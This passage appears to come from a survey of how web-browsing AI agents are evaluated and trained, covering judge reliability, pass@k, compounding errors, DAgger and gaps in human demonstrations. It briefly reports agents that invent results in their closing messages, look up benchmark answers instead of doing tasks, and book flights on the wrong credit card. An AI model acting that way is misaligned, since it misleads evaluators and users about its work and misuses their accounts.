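| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% |

Browser Use scored nearly 90% on WebVoyager but 30% here. Four of the six agents did about equally well, including SeeAct, which was more than a year old. The simple search agent solved nearly half of the easy tasks it tried, about as many as Agent-E, though the search agent was allowed to use Google. It solved only 3% of the hard tasks it tried.

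The table compares agents that were allowed different numbers of steps. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E had to stop after 25 steps, and Claude Computer Use 3.7 after 50, with its extended reasoning switched off to save money. Operator ran in OpenAI's own browser, where its attempts often produced more than 100 screenshots. On tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person. At that rate, a task that takes a person 11 steps would take Operator about 29, which is over the 25-step limit for the three open-source agents. The limit may not have lowered those agents' success rates much, because they tended to commit to one route and repeat themselves when it failed.

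### How reliable are automatic judges?

Having people review every attempt is slow, so most projects use a language model as the judge. In WebJudge, built by Xue and colleagues, the model first lists the requirements stated in the task, such as a price limit. It then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those rated 3 or higher. Finally, the model reads the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

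WebJudge does not receive the agent's closing message. These messages often contained invented results, which led WebVoyager's judge to mark failed attempts as successful. Using o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts on average, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

An agreement rate of 85% still leaves about 45 wrong verdicts in 300 tasks. The overall success rate can be more accurate than the individual verdicts because wrong passes offset wrong failures. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a similar judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts. The judge passed 7 attempts that people had failed and failed 14 that they had passed, so its success rate was too low by 7 attempts, or 4.7 points.

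The errors don't cancel equally for every agent. WebJudge with o4-mini scored Operator 3 points lower than people did, but it scored Claude Computer Use 3.7 lower by 9 points, which widened Operator's lead over Claude from 5 points to 11. Human and automatic judging also ranked two Claude models in opposite orders in results that Steel.dev lists from Yutori, the company behind the Navigator agent.

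| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Some of the difference comes from what the judge counts as success. WebJudge's instructions are strict about filters. An agent fails if it sets the filter to under $25 when the task asks for items under $50. It also fails if it types all the requirements into a search box, because the results may not meet them. A user who only wanted one suitable item might be satisfied in either case.

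Success rates also depend on what the judge is asked. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) took existing recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open model Qwen2.5-VL attempting 300 tasks. They asked judges whether each attempt had probably succeeded and, separately, whether the record showed that it had. With one judge, which saw only the final screenshot, Claude's lead fell from 8.33 points on the first question to 1.33 on the second. The lead also shrank in the four other combinations of judge and screenshots, though in two of them the change could have been due to chance.

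One of their tasks was to select the product in the second row and second column of a page. Claude chose correctly, and Qwen clicked the second product in the first row. Both final screenshots showed a product page that didn't indicate where the product had been in the grid. The judge passed both attempts when asked what had probably happened, but neither when asked what the record proved. After the researchers added the missing positions, the judge passed only Claude's attempt, whichever question it was asked.

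Better evidence helps automated judges agree with people. The judge in *WebRetriever* (2026) also reads the requests that a page sends to its server, which can show exactly which filters the agent applied. It agreed with people on 97% of attempts by three of the agents in the Online-Mind2Web audit, compared with 87% for the best version of WebJudge. But the *WebRetriever* judge also used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the requests may not account for the whole improvement.

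### What changes when the agent stays the same

Gupta and colleagues describe the conditions of their MolmoWeb evaluation in unusual detail and measured the effects of several of them. The table shows three changes, all tested on WebVoyager.

| Change | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit raised from 30 to 100 | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| Random instead of greedy sampling | MolmoWeb | 61.4% | 68.5% |
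| Four attempts instead of one | MolmoWeb, 8 billion parameters | 78.2% | 94.7% |

The higher step limit also added 10 points on Online-Mind2Web, but only about 1 point on a fourth benchmark, WebTailBench. An agent needs spare steps to recover from a wrong turn, so a low limit lowers the scores of slow agents as well as incapable ones. With a high limit, however, users have to wait longer. Operator took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks.

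Gupta and colleagues found that greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely next token, could leave MolmoWeb repeatedly clicking the same spot or scrolling after this had already failed. Greedy sampling caused the same problem in WebShop. The best random setting drew each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 80%.

MolmoWeb's testers also restarted an attempt up to 10 times if the browser or connection failed. This is reasonable for measuring the model, but a user would experience those failures. Suppose the agent completes 80% of tasks when the browser works, and the browser breaks down in 10% of attempts. The score would be close to 80% with restarts and 72% without them. The paper doesn't report how often restarts were needed, so their actual effect is unknown.

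Other choices affected which tasks the agent faced. The team updated expired dates, used a version of WebVoyager without tasks considered infeasible, and ran the tests on a service that can solve some CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Such adjustments are hard to avoid on live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026) notes that scores can drift as sites change, and its team ran all the compared models within the same period.

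Training can also tailor an agent to a benchmark. Some of MolmoWeb's training tasks used the same websites as the benchmarks, and the team used WebVoyager's judge to select generated sessions for training. The agent may therefore have learned from attempts that suited this judge, including some it wrongly passed. This could partly explain why MolmoWeb scored 78.2% on WebVoyager but only 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web, although Online-Mind2Web is also harder and has a stricter judge.

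### One attempt or four

The 94.7% in the table is a pass@4 score. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so Gupta and colleagues ran m = 5 attempts per task and counted the number of successes, c. They then calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

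If 2 of the 5 attempts at a task succeeded and k is 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick two attempts. C(3, 2) = 3 of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Squaring the 60% failure rate and subtracting the result from 1 would give only 0.64, because that calculation allows the same failed attempt to be picked twice. The benchmark's score is the average pass@2 over all its tasks.

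On Online-Mind2Web, four attempts raised MolmoWeb's score from 35.3% to 60.5%. If every task had been equally difficult and every attempt independent, the score would have been about 82%, and over 99% on WebVoyager. The actual scores are lower because the agent fails some tasks nearly every time, so more attempts help mainly with tasks it can already do some of the time.

Pass@4 counts a task as solved if the judge passes any of four attempts, but a user who runs four attempts still has to choose which one to accept. In MolmoWeb's evaluation, the same judge selected the best attempt and scored it, so a wrong selection could not lower the score. The 94.7% is therefore an upper limit on the success rate a user would get from four attempts.

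Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If an agent always fails a task and the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, the task has a 5% chance of counting as solved with one attempt and an 18.5% chance with four.

An agent cannot try many tasks four times. It can search for a bookshop's opening hours four times without harm, but four successful attempts to book a flight could produce four bookings. The single-attempt score is the relevant one for such tasks.

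### Online-Mind2Web scores in late 2026

The latest results come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released the MolmoWeb 2 agents on December 2, 2026. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) describes three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters. According to Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a summary of Ai2's announcement, the largest model completed 75.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash at 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged the results.

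Ai2's earlier figure of 35.3% came from WebJudge with o4-mini, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But changing the judge moved scores by at most about 14 points in the Online-Mind2Web comparisons above, and these two scores differ by 40 points, so most of the improvement is probably real.

Several higher scores were public by April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% for an agent that used only screenshots, without describing the judge or the surrounding program. Browser Use reported 97% for its commercial agent. Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* explains that a coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly tested the system, studied its failures and rewrote it. The biggest improvement came from letting the web agent write Python code to extract data from pages. Müller kept all 300 tasks and published the results.

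Browser Use also wrote its own judge, arguing that one relying on screenshots would treat data collected by code as invented. The judge's instructions appear in GitTeam's *Online-Mind2Web*, a copy of the company's public repository. This judge evaluates the agent's final response, accepts reasonable interpretations of the task, and passes a "not found" answer if the search was thorough. WebJudge ignores the final response and requires exact filters. The 97% and Operator's 61% therefore reflect different definitions of success as well as different agents.

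Müller acknowledges that this kind of automated improvement tends to overfit by producing fixes for particular test tasks. The loop had access to only a training portion of the data, and Müller rejected solutions that were too specific. The post reports that scores also rose on older datasets, but gives no separate Online-Mind2Web score for tasks outside the training portion.

On Online-Mind2Web, Claude Opus 4.6 has an even wider range of scores than Operator. Steel.dev lists 90.5% for the model in a system called Agent Browser Protocol, while Müller lists 86% for the same combination and Ai2 measured 65.8%. The program around the model and the scoring method probably both contributed to the difference.

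OSU NLP Group tries to make results comparable on its official *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*. It keeps human and automatic scores separate, requires agents to start on the specified website, and asks for o4-mini as the automatic judge. Developers can also have people review their agent's attempts. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* describes one such service, in which several reviewers judge each task and a further check resolves disagreements.

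In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton-led team (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran the agents itself, testing nine models on nine benchmarks with shared software. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% with *SeeAct* and 40.0% with *Browser Use*. The team has since paused adding new models, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page, so there are no such results for the newest agents.

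Kapoor and colleagues also read logs from four of their other benchmarks. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and some had used the wrong credit card when booking flights. An ordinary success rate can count a looked-up answer as a success, and it counts a booking on the wrong card the same as any other failure.

An agent that scores high on one benchmark can score much lower on another. MolmoWeb 2's largest model scored 94.2% on WebVoyager but 46.0% on Odysseys, a set of more complex browsing tasks. On ClawBench, which has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, the top score was 33.3% as of May 2026, according to the benchmark's description on Ecosyste.ms.

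### A checklist for reading a success rate

- Is it the share of steps that match a recording, or the share of tasks completed in a browser?
- Which tasks did the testers remove or rewrite, and how many steps does a person need for the rest?
- Did the agent's developers train or tune it on the same tasks or websites?
- Who judged the attempts, with what evidence, and how often does that judge agree with people?
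- How many steps, restarts and attempts did each agent get, and who chose between the attempts?
- Did the same team run all the agents in the comparison, with the same judge and at about the same time?
- Is the lead larger than chance would explain? With 300 tasks, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points in each direction.

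## Why do small mistakes grow into failed tasks?

A web agent that gets most steps right can still fail most tasks, because a task has many steps and one mistake may be enough to fail it. If the agent was trained only on demonstrations, a mistake can also lead to a page that no demonstrator visited, so the training data has no example of what to do next. This mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift. How much damage a mistake does depends largely on whether the agent notices it and can still undo it.

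### Success over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, it will complete about 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% of twenty-step tasks (0.95²⁰).

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate of any agent with a constant risk of failure. The recordings in Mind2Web average 7.3 steps, while the human demonstrations that Gupta and colleagues collected average 20.8. An agent with a 5% risk of failing at each step would complete 69% of 7.3-step tasks and 34% of 20.8-step tasks.

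The calculation makes three assumptions, and none holds exactly on the web. Steps vary in difficulty, since choosing dates in a pop-up calendar is harder than pressing "Search". Errors are also not independent, because an agent that types the wrong date will see the wrong flights on every later page.

The third assumption, that every error is fatal, is the least accurate. An agent that opens the wrong search result can return to the list with the back button, losing only two steps. But it may be unable to undo submitting a form that places an order or sends an email. If the 95% agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its rate of fatal errors falls to 2.5% per step, and its success rate on twenty-step tasks rises from 36% to 60%, provided it has enough spare steps for the repairs.

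Ishmam and Marino call a task recoverable if some sequence of actions within the remaining step limit would complete it. Every failed attempt at a solvable task therefore has a first fatal step, after which success is impossible. They used GPT-5.5 to find the first mistake in failed attempts by small agents, and two people marked the first fatal step in 200 of those attempts. The step GPT-5.5 flagged came before the fatal step in 93% of cases and was the same step in the other 7%. Some of the flagged steps may have been harmless. But if most were real mistakes, the typical attempt went wrong while the task was still possible, and the agent then used up its remaining steps without recovering.

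### Where the squared horizon comes from

The best-known theoretical result about cloning looks more pessimistic than this arithmetic. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the performance lost to a clone's errors can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in a task.

Their setting has T steps, and each step can cost between 0 and 1. For example, a self-driving car might pay 1 for every second it spends off the road. The clone errs with probability ε at each step, as measured on states the expert visits. The argument has three parts:

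1. Until its first error, the clone is in states the expert would also have reached, so its error rate is ε.
2. After that error, it may be somewhere unfamiliar, where its training gives no limit on its error rate. In the worst case, it pays 1 at every remaining step.
3. A first error at step t therefore costs at most T − t + 1.

Adding up the possible first errors gives

extra cost ≤ Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

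With a 1% error rate, the middle expression is 0.55 for ten steps and 2.1 for twenty, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the possible loss. Some problems do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the formula for one, a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. By that formula, a 1% error rate leads to an average of 1.9 wrong outputs out of 20, instead of the 0.2 expected if errors did not carry over.

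Most web tasks have a different kind of cost, because a judge or program scores them once, at the end. An agent that goes wrong at step 2 loses one success, exactly as it would at step 19. Replacing T − t + 1 with 1 in the sum gives

loss in success probability ≤ Σₜ ε = εT

With a 1% error rate, the agent loses at most 10 percentage points over ten steps and 20 points over twenty. This linear bound is consistent with the squared bound, which measures total loss over T steps on a scale from 0 to T. Dividing the squared bound by T gives the linear bound for a score from 0 to 1.

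Papers on agents often quote the squared version without making this distinction. Ishmam and Marino cite a bound of order εT², although each of their tasks receives a single score of 0 or 1. Their own guarantee, which is for success rates, contains T only to the first power. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) also cites quadratic growth for programming tasks that end in a single pass-or-fail result. The squared bound is still the right one when harm accumulates, for example when an agent sends a wrong email at every step after its first mistake.

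### DAgger: labeling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which adds examples from the states the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would take there.
4. Add the labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

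After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. During step 2, the expert may take some of the actions, usually fewer each round. This prevents a weak early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A driver cloned from a human did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. DAgger added about 1,000 labeled examples per round, and after 15 rounds its driver never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's policy learned to get free because later rounds included labels for those positions.

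Its guarantee depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε on its own states then does worse than the expert by at most uTε over T steps. For a task with a single score, u is the largest drop in the expert's chance of success. If a wrong click lowers that chance by at most 10 percentage points, a policy with a 5% error rate loses at most 10 points over 20 steps. The corresponding limit for cloning is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. But u describes the worst case, so one page with an irreversible button is enough to raise it to 1.

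DAgger is hard to use on live websites. The learner has to act on real sites while it is still unreliable, so it may place orders or send messages by mistake. A person then has to label every state it reached, in every round. If reading a page and choosing an action takes 30 seconds, labeling 1,000 attempts of 30 steps each takes 250 hours per round. By the time the person labels a state, the page may have changed or the login may have expired, and someone working from a saved screenshot cannot scroll down to see the rest of the page.

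A stronger model can replace the human expert. Li and colleagues trained small models to fix software bugs while a larger model labeled every state and took some of the turns. The small models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those from the best alternative training method.

Ishmam and Marino applied a similar idea to web agents. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite a cloned agent's responses from its first mistake onward, using the pages the agent had actually seen. Training on about 360 corrected steps from 15 failed attempts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 29.8% to 41.1%. Training a 9-billion-parameter clone for more passes through the original demonstrations left its success rate at about 25%.

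One comparison tests DAgger's central idea quite directly. When GPT-5.5 took over after a mistake and finished the task itself, an agent trained on the result succeeded 17.5% of the time. When GPT-5.5 instead corrected the steps the agent had taken, but wrote in GPT-5.5's usual style, success was 33.0%. The rest of the improvement came from having GPT-5.5 imitate the agent's style. The websites ran in containers that could replay each attempt, which live sites do not allow.

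### When the horizon need not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that cloning with the logarithmic loss is better than the classical result suggests. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, their bound has the form

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ c · R · log(|Π| / δ) / n

J is the average total reward, R is the largest total reward a session can earn, and n is the number of recorded sessions. |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and c is a constant. The horizon T does not appear in the bound.

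A simple version of the argument treats the whole session as the unit. Suppose a candidate policy has probability p of differing from the expert at some point in a session. The chance that it matches the expert in all n recorded sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn), so a poor candidate is very unlikely to match many sessions. With 1,000 candidates and 200 recorded sessions, we can be 95% confident that a candidate matching all of them will differ from the expert in at most about 5% of new sessions, whether a session has 10 steps or 100.

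The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's, which concerns how much harm a given error rate per step could do. Foster and colleagues study how many sessions a clone needs to do well, and they find that longer tasks don't necessarily require more.

Human browsing meets some of their conditions:

- The training uses the logarithmic loss, as almost all web agents do.
- The same parameters choose the action at every step. If each step had its own separate model, log |Π| would grow with T and the horizon would return to the bound.
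- The total reward is limited. A task with a single score has R = 1. If every step earned its own reward, R would be T and the bound would grow in proportion to the horizon.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy, which is impossible if people act on information that the agent never receives. Memory limits can cause the same problem. Gupta and colleagues' agent receives only the current page and its last ten actions, so it cannot reproduce a choice that depends on a price seen fifteen steps earlier. In a demonstration of average length, nearly half of the steps come after more than ten earlier actions.

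Annotators also often choose different actions on the same page. Foster and colleagues cover this case, but the main term of their error bound becomes proportional to √(log(|Π|/δ)/n), so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many sessions instead of 10 times. The bound still doesn't have to depend on the horizon.

The bound also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it doesn't cover websites absent from training. It doesn't show that any existing dataset is large enough, either. Counting every setting of 4 billion 16-bit weights makes log |Π| about 44 billion, while WebChain has 31,725 sessions. Pretraining probably makes the effective number of candidates far smaller, but predicting a real agent's success rate from the formula requires knowing how much smaller.

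These conditions may explain why the kart clone didn't improve with more data. Its controller was a linear function of the image's pixels, which was probably too simple to reproduce how a human drives. A language model is much more flexible, so the experiment is weak evidence that more recordings won't help a web agent. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, interactive labeling cannot improve on their form of cloning in the worst case. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on the particular problem, such as whether recovery is easy.

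### What agents do after a mistake

A common failure on the web resembles Mario's. The agent clicks or scrolls, nothing useful happens, and it repeats the action until it runs out of steps. Ishmam and Marino used the same 4-billion-parameter model with each training method and sorted 309 attempts per method by outcome.

| Training | Attempts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | about 97% |
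| Cloning the actions | about 62.5% |
| Cloning the actions and written reasoning | 15.5–19.4% |
| GPT-5.5 takes over after the mistake | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 corrects the agent's own steps | about 8.7% |

The prompted model looped most often, so imitation did not create the looping. Behavior cloning reduced it, and training on corrections for pages the agent itself had reached reduced it further. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.5, so the percentages could differ for agents trained on human demonstrations.

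The agent's own history may help keep it in a loop. Many agents receive a list of their past actions as input. In human recordings, one scroll often follows another, so a model can learn to repeat the last action. A person stops when the page no longer moves, but the model may have few examples of that moment. Each useless scroll then adds another scroll to its input. Always choosing the most likely action can make loops worse. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) calls this kind of problem feedback-driven covariate shift and traces its first observation to work by Pomerleau in 1989. It argues that this same shift, in a more visible form, is behind cases that some researchers attribute to the learner mistaking a correlation for a cause.

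Other mistakes spread without being repeated. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to open one person's profile while the page was loading slowly behind a pop-up. The agent assumed the profile had opened, but the browser was still showing someone else's, so its next actions applied to the wrong person. Each of those actions could have been correct on the intended page, so this kind of error is hard to notice from the actions alone.

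### Does the error rate rise during a task?

One error seems to make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents call software tools. After a call that left the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so too, with the model and task held fixed. In another set of 2,518 attempts, agents seldom noticed their own errors, and many never recovered from the first one.

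An effect of that size need not make errors multiply without limit. Suppose an agent errs 5% of the time after a correct step and 27.7% of the time after an error. Its long-run error rate is 0.05 / (1 − 0.227), or about 6.5%, which is only about 30% higher than if it erred 5% of the time at every step. But the errors cluster, so some attempts have none and others go badly wrong. This fits the conclusion of a survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), that long attempts tend either to go well or to fail completely. The survey describes independent errors as a useful starting model but not a confirmed law.

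Xue and colleagues' human-judged results on Online-Mind2Web allow a rough test of whether web agents face a constant risk of failure at each step. Suppose easy, medium and hard tasks average 4, 8 and 15 steps, which is consistent with the benchmark's definitions. If the risk per step is constant, an agent's success on easy tasks predicts its success on medium and hard ones.

| Agent | Easy, measured | Medium, predicted | Medium, measured | Hard, predicted | Hard, measured |
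|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 83% | 69% | 58% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90% | 82% | 49% | 68% | 32% |
| SeeAct | 60% | 36% | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| Browser Use | 55% | 31% | 27% | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 57% | 32% | 20% | 12% | 15% |
| Agent-E | 49% | 24% | 27% | 7% | 7% |

For five of the six agents, the predictions are within 12 points of the measured rates, though usually too high. Claude Computer Use 3.7 did far worse on longer tasks than a constant risk implies. Errors that lead to more errors would produce this pattern, but so would harder steps in longer tasks or a limit on the number of steps. The assumed averages also affect the predictions.

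Wang and colleagues gained more control by deliberately lengthening tasks in four settings, including the web. They collected over 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models. As tasks grew longer, success fell, and planning and memory errors made up a larger share of the failures. On the web, they lengthened tasks by joining several independent ones. An agent that completes 80% of single tasks should complete only 64% of pairs even if the first task has no effect on the second, so a falling success rate alone does not show that errors compound. The change in the kinds of failure is more informative because it suggests that long tasks are difficult in ways that short ones are not.

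These experiments mostly tested prompted models. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests the 72-billion-parameter version of OpenCUA, which was trained on human recordings, on tasks that span several applications. OpenCUA completed none of the long-horizon tasks, even with three attempts at each. But Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general open model, also scored zero, and the much stronger Kimi-K3 scored only 27%. Long tasks are therefore hard for agents with very different training, and we can't attribute OpenCUA's zero to imitation alone.

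## What do recordings of human browsing leave out?

A recording shows the pages a person saw and what they did there, but not why they did it, what they already knew, or which part of the page prompted a click. Developers often remove sessions that contain mistakes, and websites change after the recording. Written reasoning and examples of recovery from mistakes have both raised agents' success rates, but text added afterwards can't reliably supply a fact that the demonstrator knew but didn't record.

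### The reasons behind a click

In the bookshop task, the person clicked the shop's own site instead of a business directory. The recording doesn't show whether they suspected that the directory was out of date or simply clicked the top result. These reasons would lead to different clicks if the directory were listed first.

Few datasets include people's own reasons for their actions. *OPeRA* (2025), a collection of online shopping sessions, has 28,904 recorded actions but only 604 explanations from the shoppers, about one for every 48 actions.

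The OpenCUA project added reasons afterwards. Wang and colleagues first trained a model on only the screenshots and actions from about 27,000 recordings. It succeeded at 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning, using three components:

- The reflector compares the screenshots before and after each action and judges whether the step was correct and necessary.
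- The generator receives the task, the earlier steps and the action the person took, and writes reasoning that leads to that action. A red marker on the screenshot shows where the person clicked.
- The summarizer rewrites vague task descriptions and scores each session.

The agent learns to write the reasoning and then the action. With this and other changes, such as adding general text to the training data, an agent trained on a similar number of recordings had a success rate of 18.5%. Two smaller experiments tested parts of the method.

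| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning that also reviews earlier steps | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| Training on three formats instead of one | 13.1% | 18.5% |

Of the three formats, the first is a short description of the action, the second puts reasoning before that description, and the third puts a description of the screen before both. In use, the agent did best with the second format. The screen descriptions tended to mention things irrelevant to the task. With longer reasoning, the agent completed about 14 more of the 369 tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect the improvement came from better self-correction.

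Claude wrote each explanation after seeing the action, so the explanations are not the demonstrators' own. If someone clicked the shop's site because it was listed first, Claude might still write that official sites are more reliable. The agent could even learn more from that explanation than from the real reason. The results show that written reasoning helps a model act, but they don't show that Claude worked out what people were thinking.

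When the demonstrator is a model, the record already includes its reasoning. The small agent trained on GPT-5.5's sessions did much better when it cloned that text too. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measured what each kind of text adds for Qwen-3, a 4-billion-parameter model. Cloning actions alone lowered success from 20.4% to 18.5%. In a separate test on one version of the websites, adding only one of reasoning, plans or notes to the actions raised success by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding all three raised it by 15.

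### Facts that only the demonstrator knows

Suppose a demonstrator is asked whether Harbour Books will open on a Monday that is a public holiday, and already knows that the shop closes on public holidays. They open the page of regular hours, which lists Monday as 9 am to 5 pm, and report that the shop will be closed. The answer is right, but nothing on the recorded pages supports it. A model trained on many sessions like this learns to check very little and state things it has not read.

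Leo Gao describes this problem in the post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. People who know a subject well ask few questions about it, and a clone asks just as few, even if it knows much less. Write h for the fact the clone is missing and a for an action. The clone's probability for the action is

P(a) = Σₕ P(a | h) P(h)

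Choosing actions this way is equivalent to guessing h and then treating the guess as an observation. Suppose that in the recordings, demonstrators who knew the shops answered "closed" 70% of the time and "open" 30%. If the pages give no clue, a perfect clone picks its answer at random in the same proportions and sounds equally sure of either one. More recordings of the same kind would not fix this, because the agent needs to look for a holiday notice and the demonstrators had no reason to do so.

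Gao's main worry is that a developer who forgets to give the model an important fact will get no warning, because the model fills the gap with a guess. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators will look up things it doesn't need to. Even when the model and its demonstrators have the same information, a model that is worse at arithmetic than they are will use a calculator too rarely.

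WebGPT's interface showed people and the model nearly the same pages, but it could not remove differences in what they already knew. The human comparisons collected after the demonstrations probably helped with this, since labelers marked down unsupported claims.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a puzzle in which the demonstrations leave out a step. One door hides gold worth 10 points, and another hides a tiger that loses the agent 100. The agent can first listen for the tiger by giving up 1 point. The demonstrator already knows where the tiger is, so they never listen. An agent trained to copy them therefore picks a door at random and averages −45 points, while an agent that listens first gets close to 9. On the web, listening might correspond to opening the account page to see which plan a customer has before changing it. People recording themselves on their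 own accounts would seldom need to do that.

A wrong guess can also mislead the model at later steps. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the recordings the opened box always contains the prize. A model trained on them has to guess. Once it has picked box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half:

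P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an action chosen without the expert's information. In the model's history, its own guess looks the same as an expert's choice, though only the expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is. Suppose a web agent renewing a library card guesses which branch its user belongs to. The people in the recordings picked their own branch, so at the next step the model may treat its guess as the choice of someone who knew, and never check it.

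Ortega and colleagues show that training can correct this error if the model acts and the expert supplies the action they would have taken instead. This method resembles DAgger and has the same practical problems on live websites. The error also disappears if the observation contains the hidden fact, as when the library's page displays the user's branch.

Gao notes that reinforcement learning encourages the model to be calibrated, because overconfidence and excessive caution both reduce its reward. But a flawed reward can introduce new problems. The usual KL penalty also penalizes a change that fixes overconfidence as much as any other change.

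The case for this is mainly theoretical. Gao cites false statements by GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a real example, but such statements can have other causes. To measure the problem in web agents, researchers would need to know what each demonstrator knew, which recordings don't include.

### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

On a typical order form, people type their name, email address and phone number, then click "Submit" because the form is complete. A model that receives its previous action as input could learn the simpler rule of clicking "Submit" after typing a phone number. Both rules fit nearly every recording, including any that the developers set aside for testing. But if a pop-up blocked the email box in 10% of the agent's own attempts, an agent following the simpler rule would submit 10% of its forms without an email address.

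de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a cloned driver that can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the model can predict braking very well by watching the light. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, and the model may never brake.

They tested the idea by drawing the player's previous action on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, a model with this extra information predicted an expert's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, but played worse. They also cite another team's driving experiment, in which a model that received its past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. When it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

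Step accuracy on recordings therefore can't show whether an agent benefits from seeing its past actions. WebCPM's model matched fewer recorded steps without its past actions, but it would have done so whether it used them well or badly. Tests in a working environment are more informative. On OSWorld, Wang and colleagues found that an agent given its three most recent screenshots did substantially better than one given only the current screenshot. Removing the history would probably do more harm than good.

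de Haan and colleagues instead train one model that can act on any subset of its inputs, and then search for the best subset. They compare the rewards that different subsets earn, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree. Twenty possible cues would give about a million subsets, so the search tries a sample and estimates how much each cue helps. Asking the expert in this way took far fewer questions than DAgger.

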